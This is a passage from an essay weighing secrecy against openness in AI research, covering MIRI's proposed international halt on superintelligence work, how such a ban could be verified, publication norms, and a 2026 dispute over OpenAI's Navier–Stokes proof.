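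By this argument, a secret needs to last only as long as the precaution takes. OpenAI's method for training o1 stayed secret for about four months after the company announced the model, which would be long enough for a three-month safety test. But a company doesn't have to use that time for safety testing, and OpenAI used part of it to announce a stronger model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for which Grace studied Szilard's patent, announced in November 2018 that it would keep new results private by default and publish only those it had a specific reason to release. MIRI was studying how to make advanced AI safe, and its leaders worried that the same insights might help others build more powerful systems. Two years later they said that this line of research had largely failed. We don't know of any result that a rival would have wanted, so the policy never had a real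 test. But the secrecy made it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes or learn from the failure.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more concerned about theft. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the leading companies' algorithmic secrets might be worth as much as ten or a hundred times more computing power, and that China was getting them because of poor security. He wanted companies to eventually protect these secrets the way governments protect their most sensitive ones. One of his examples was Fermi's measurement of carbon, because he believed that withholding it had helped send the German bomb project down the wrong path.

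That example is weaker than he thought, because Heisenberg had already guessed the value and Germany lacked graphite pure enough to use it fully. But the case for better security doesn't depend on that example. A developer can adopt at least the lower levels of RAND's framework while its researchers keep publishing on other subjects. However, DeepSeek seems to have worked out the core of o1's method independently, and security can't prevent independent discovery. Guarding a few insights can probably preserve a lead of some months, but it won't stop other developers from eventually reaching the same capability.

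### Stopping the research itself

MIRI's researchers now want governments to go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, to progress towards *superintelligence*. They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. They don't think one country could stop this progress alone. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

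The draft agreement would ban AI training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. For comparison, training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These limits would not hold for long if research continued, because better algorithms get the same result from less computing. Suppose the computing needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. A run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, will then match what used to take 10^24 after

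ln(100) / ln(*g*) years.

Scher and colleagues put *g* at 3, which gives a little over four years. Epoch AI thinks it may be 10 or more, which gives two years or less. Officials could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which the drafters consider wrong and perhaps impossible. The drafters also worry about sudden jumps such as the transformer, which by the estimate they cite equaled about two years of ordinary progress. A quite different approach to AI might also succeed with far fewer chips.

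The agreement would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many sites, and on faster AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

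MIRI's proposal is more drastic than field-wide secrecy because it would end the prohibited work altogether. Livermore's fusion scientists could not publish many of their results, but they could keep working. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, but accept that they may have to be somewhat broad within AI.

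They cite the "born secret" rule for nuclear data, the Invention Secrecy Act and American export controls on cryptography as precedents. These show that governments have claimed such powers, but they are poor evidence that the powers work when many researchers are outside government, since academic cryptography grew despite the secrecy act and the export controls. The 1975 Asilomar conference is a more hopeful example. Biologists there agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some especially dangerous experiments and let others go ahead. But many AI researchers would be giving up the work that companies pay them to do, rather than particular experiments as the biologists did.

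### How would inspectors find a banned idea?

AI research is harder to detect than a missile factory because a researcher can have an idea anywhere. The drafters' proposal depends on few people being able to do this research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum.

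Governments could also demand an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the agreement's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help enforce such a ban, from prepublication review to sting operations. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. The 2025 draft leaves groups twice that size unmonitored, so interviews and informants would have to detect much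 of this work.

Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting a hidden group at the next stage. Gundlach found that some of the most valuable improvements seem to show their value only at large scale. A hidden group might have such an idea but would struggle to confirm that it works without using enough chips to attract attention.

A ban would also deter most people from trying. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If it fell to 10 per cent and the logarithm of *g* fell in proportion, the yearly factor of 3 would become 3^0.1, or about 1.12, and the limits on training would last about 42 years instead of four. This deterrent effect is the best argument for a ban, because inspectors would not have to catch everyone.

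However, Scher calls the guess speculative, and it mainly concerns human researchers. He thinks AI systems may do most AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. These systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people. Governments could monitor them far more closely than they could reasonably monitor people, but only on computers the governments knew about.

All this would give governments new powers of surveillance, which some would abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people control of it. That should persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it would be accepting surveillance that is sure to happen to avoid a danger they consider remote.

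### Would officials classify the mathematics?

The investor Marc Andreessen says American officials have already discussed closing off part of AI research. He described meetings with the Biden administration to the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. By his account, officials told him not to fund AI start-ups because a few large companies with close ties to the government would control the technology. When he objected that nobody can restrict mathematics that is already public, he says, they replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

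We have only partial accounts of what the officials said. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) notes that we don't know whom Andreessen met or how they remember the meeting, and that the administration's public measures were milder than what he described.

His business partner, Ben Horowitz, recalls a narrower remark in AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). Horowitz had told a White House official that regulating AI models amounted to outlawing mathematics. The official replied that the government had done this with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of that physics was still classified.

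Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has disputed part of Andreessen's story. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*, he had been in meetings with the administration and never heard of a plan to let only a few companies build AI. His account leaves open whether anyone talked about classification.

The history fits Horowitz's version better. Congress loosened its controls on nuclear data after eight years, and laser fusion research continued in Rochester and abroad while much of the American work was secret. Horowitz wonders whether hidden results explain why fundamental physics has progressed so little since Einstein's time, but he says he doesn't know what the government hid.

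Horowitz also argues that classification achieved nothing because the Soviet Union copied the bomb anyway, but secrecy can fail against one rival and still hinder others. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities and given neither a defence.

An official would find it harder to impose the secrecy of the 1940s on AI. Neural networks rely largely on linear algebra and calculus that universities teach to undergraduates, and thousands of published papers explain how to apply this math. The government could still classify new training methods, but it would be trying to close a field that already has researchers around the world.

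### When does publishing help defenders?

Many researchers say that publishing makes everyone safer. Shevlane and Dafoe found that researchers in the debate over GPT-2 often borrowed this argument from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code for building it, reasoning that attackers could easily make their own version and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticised OpenAI's caution, saying that such models were not dangerous. When he released his team's model, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

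Publication helps only if a solution exists and can reach the people at risk without serious drawbacks. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, but AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls. Detection can also fail. When Grover's developers removed the articles that their detector caught, the detector was worse at catching the rest unless they retrained it on many new examples.

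Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research harms security more than it helps. Their framework therefore supports openness for some findings but not as a general rule. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of open research, such as economic growth, so a paper that is slightly bad for security might still be worth publishing.

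They also warn AI researchers against borrowing norms from any single field, and the warning applies to secrecy too. Nuclear physicists' habits of secrecy, for example, would be a poor fit for a technique that makes AI better at programming. That technique helps people repair software as well as attack it, whereas the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

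The argument for openness is stronger for oversight. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that open research lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, which they need in order to hold the laboratories accountable. A company that hides its training methods may also hide a danger it has noticed in them, or a way of preventing one. Other developers could then repeat a mistake that the company already knows how to avoid.

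### When a safety method also makes a better product

Bostrom proposed sharing safety methods even when other techniques stay secret, but the two are often hard to tell apart. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of a model with more than a hundred times as many weights. The company then used the method to build ChatGPT. Releasing all safety work would have meant releasing a major commercial advance, while withholding anything that makes AI more useful would have kept the method from other people trying to make models safer.

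Harmful and harmless uses are just as hard to separate. Fermi's value for carbon mattered mainly to people who wanted to build a reactor, but Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Anthropic couldn't hide the techniques behind that ability without hiding much of what makes the model good at writing code, and other companies would have to do the same.

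This supports MIRI's view that hiding a few findings cannot prevent a dangerous capability for long. But it also means MIRI's remedy would sacrifice more beneficial research. The exemption for particular uses would cover a program designed to discover drugs, but not research on a better general-purpose model, even if that model turned out to be the best at discovering drugs.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

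AI agents can also make it easier to find what someone else is hiding. In September 2026 a dispute broke out over how OpenAI came to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, is whether a smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speeds.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using AI to study the related Euler equations, which ignore a fluid's viscosity. They showed that a smooth outside force can make such a flow break down, using an approach called forcing that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Buckmaster announced the result on 7 September. The next day OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can also break down under a smooth force.

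In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had heard of his and Alpöge's progress the week before and then used the same method on the full problem. Buckmaster says almost nobody else he knew of was trying this route, and a model given only the problem would not arrive at it within a few days. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and did not get an answer. He adds that he doesn't know whether it did and is not accusing anyone.

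OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a different account. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, so they tried a new internal model on all the open ones. They gave groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, some with an outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved an Euler problem with no outside force in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

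OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. The company cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it considers this unlikely.

The proofs don't settle whether OpenAI followed a hint. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes Altman as saying the approaches appear different. Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, though OpenAI says its Euler proof does not. We would expect this similarity if OpenAI had followed a hint. But its agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been working on forcing for several years.

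If Buckmaster is right, keeping the proof private did not protect the pair, because a rival with far more computing power needed only to learn which direction they had taken. Anyone with a dangerous finding would then also have to prevent rumours about the method, and would be unwise to write up the finding with a competitor's software. A large AI developer could avoid such software more easily than a university mathematician, because it has its own tools.

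If OpenAI is right, secrecy is even less likely to work. Its researchers had only a rumour that someone had succeeded, and they wrongly took it to mean that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, when the pair had solved the Euler problem. The rumour was enough to start the search, and the agents solved the harder Navier–Stokes problem in under four days. Schrottenloher took two months to reproduce Google's circuits, although he had exact targets and an earlier paper to work from.

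The search was expensive on either account. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, that would equal about 100 years of continuous work by one agent, though many probably joined later. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. A large company or a state can afford that, but most university groups cannot. Agents therefore most reduce how long a finding can be kept secret from the rivals that Aschenbrenner worries about. The cost also limits how far openness can spread power, because few people who read a published method can afford to put 10,000 agents to work on it.

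Finding new AI techniques may take longer than solving this problem did. A computer can check every step of a proof, and OpenAI needed only 17 more hours to have this one written out and verified. But to learn whether a training method works at scale, a developer has to pay for a large training run. Agents can also miss a new idea even when a computer scores their attempts automatically, as they seem to have missed Google's in the ECDSA.Fail contest. As long as new techniques need large tests, a secret will be safest from rivals with few chips, and inspectors who can't find a banned idea may still find the computers used to test it.
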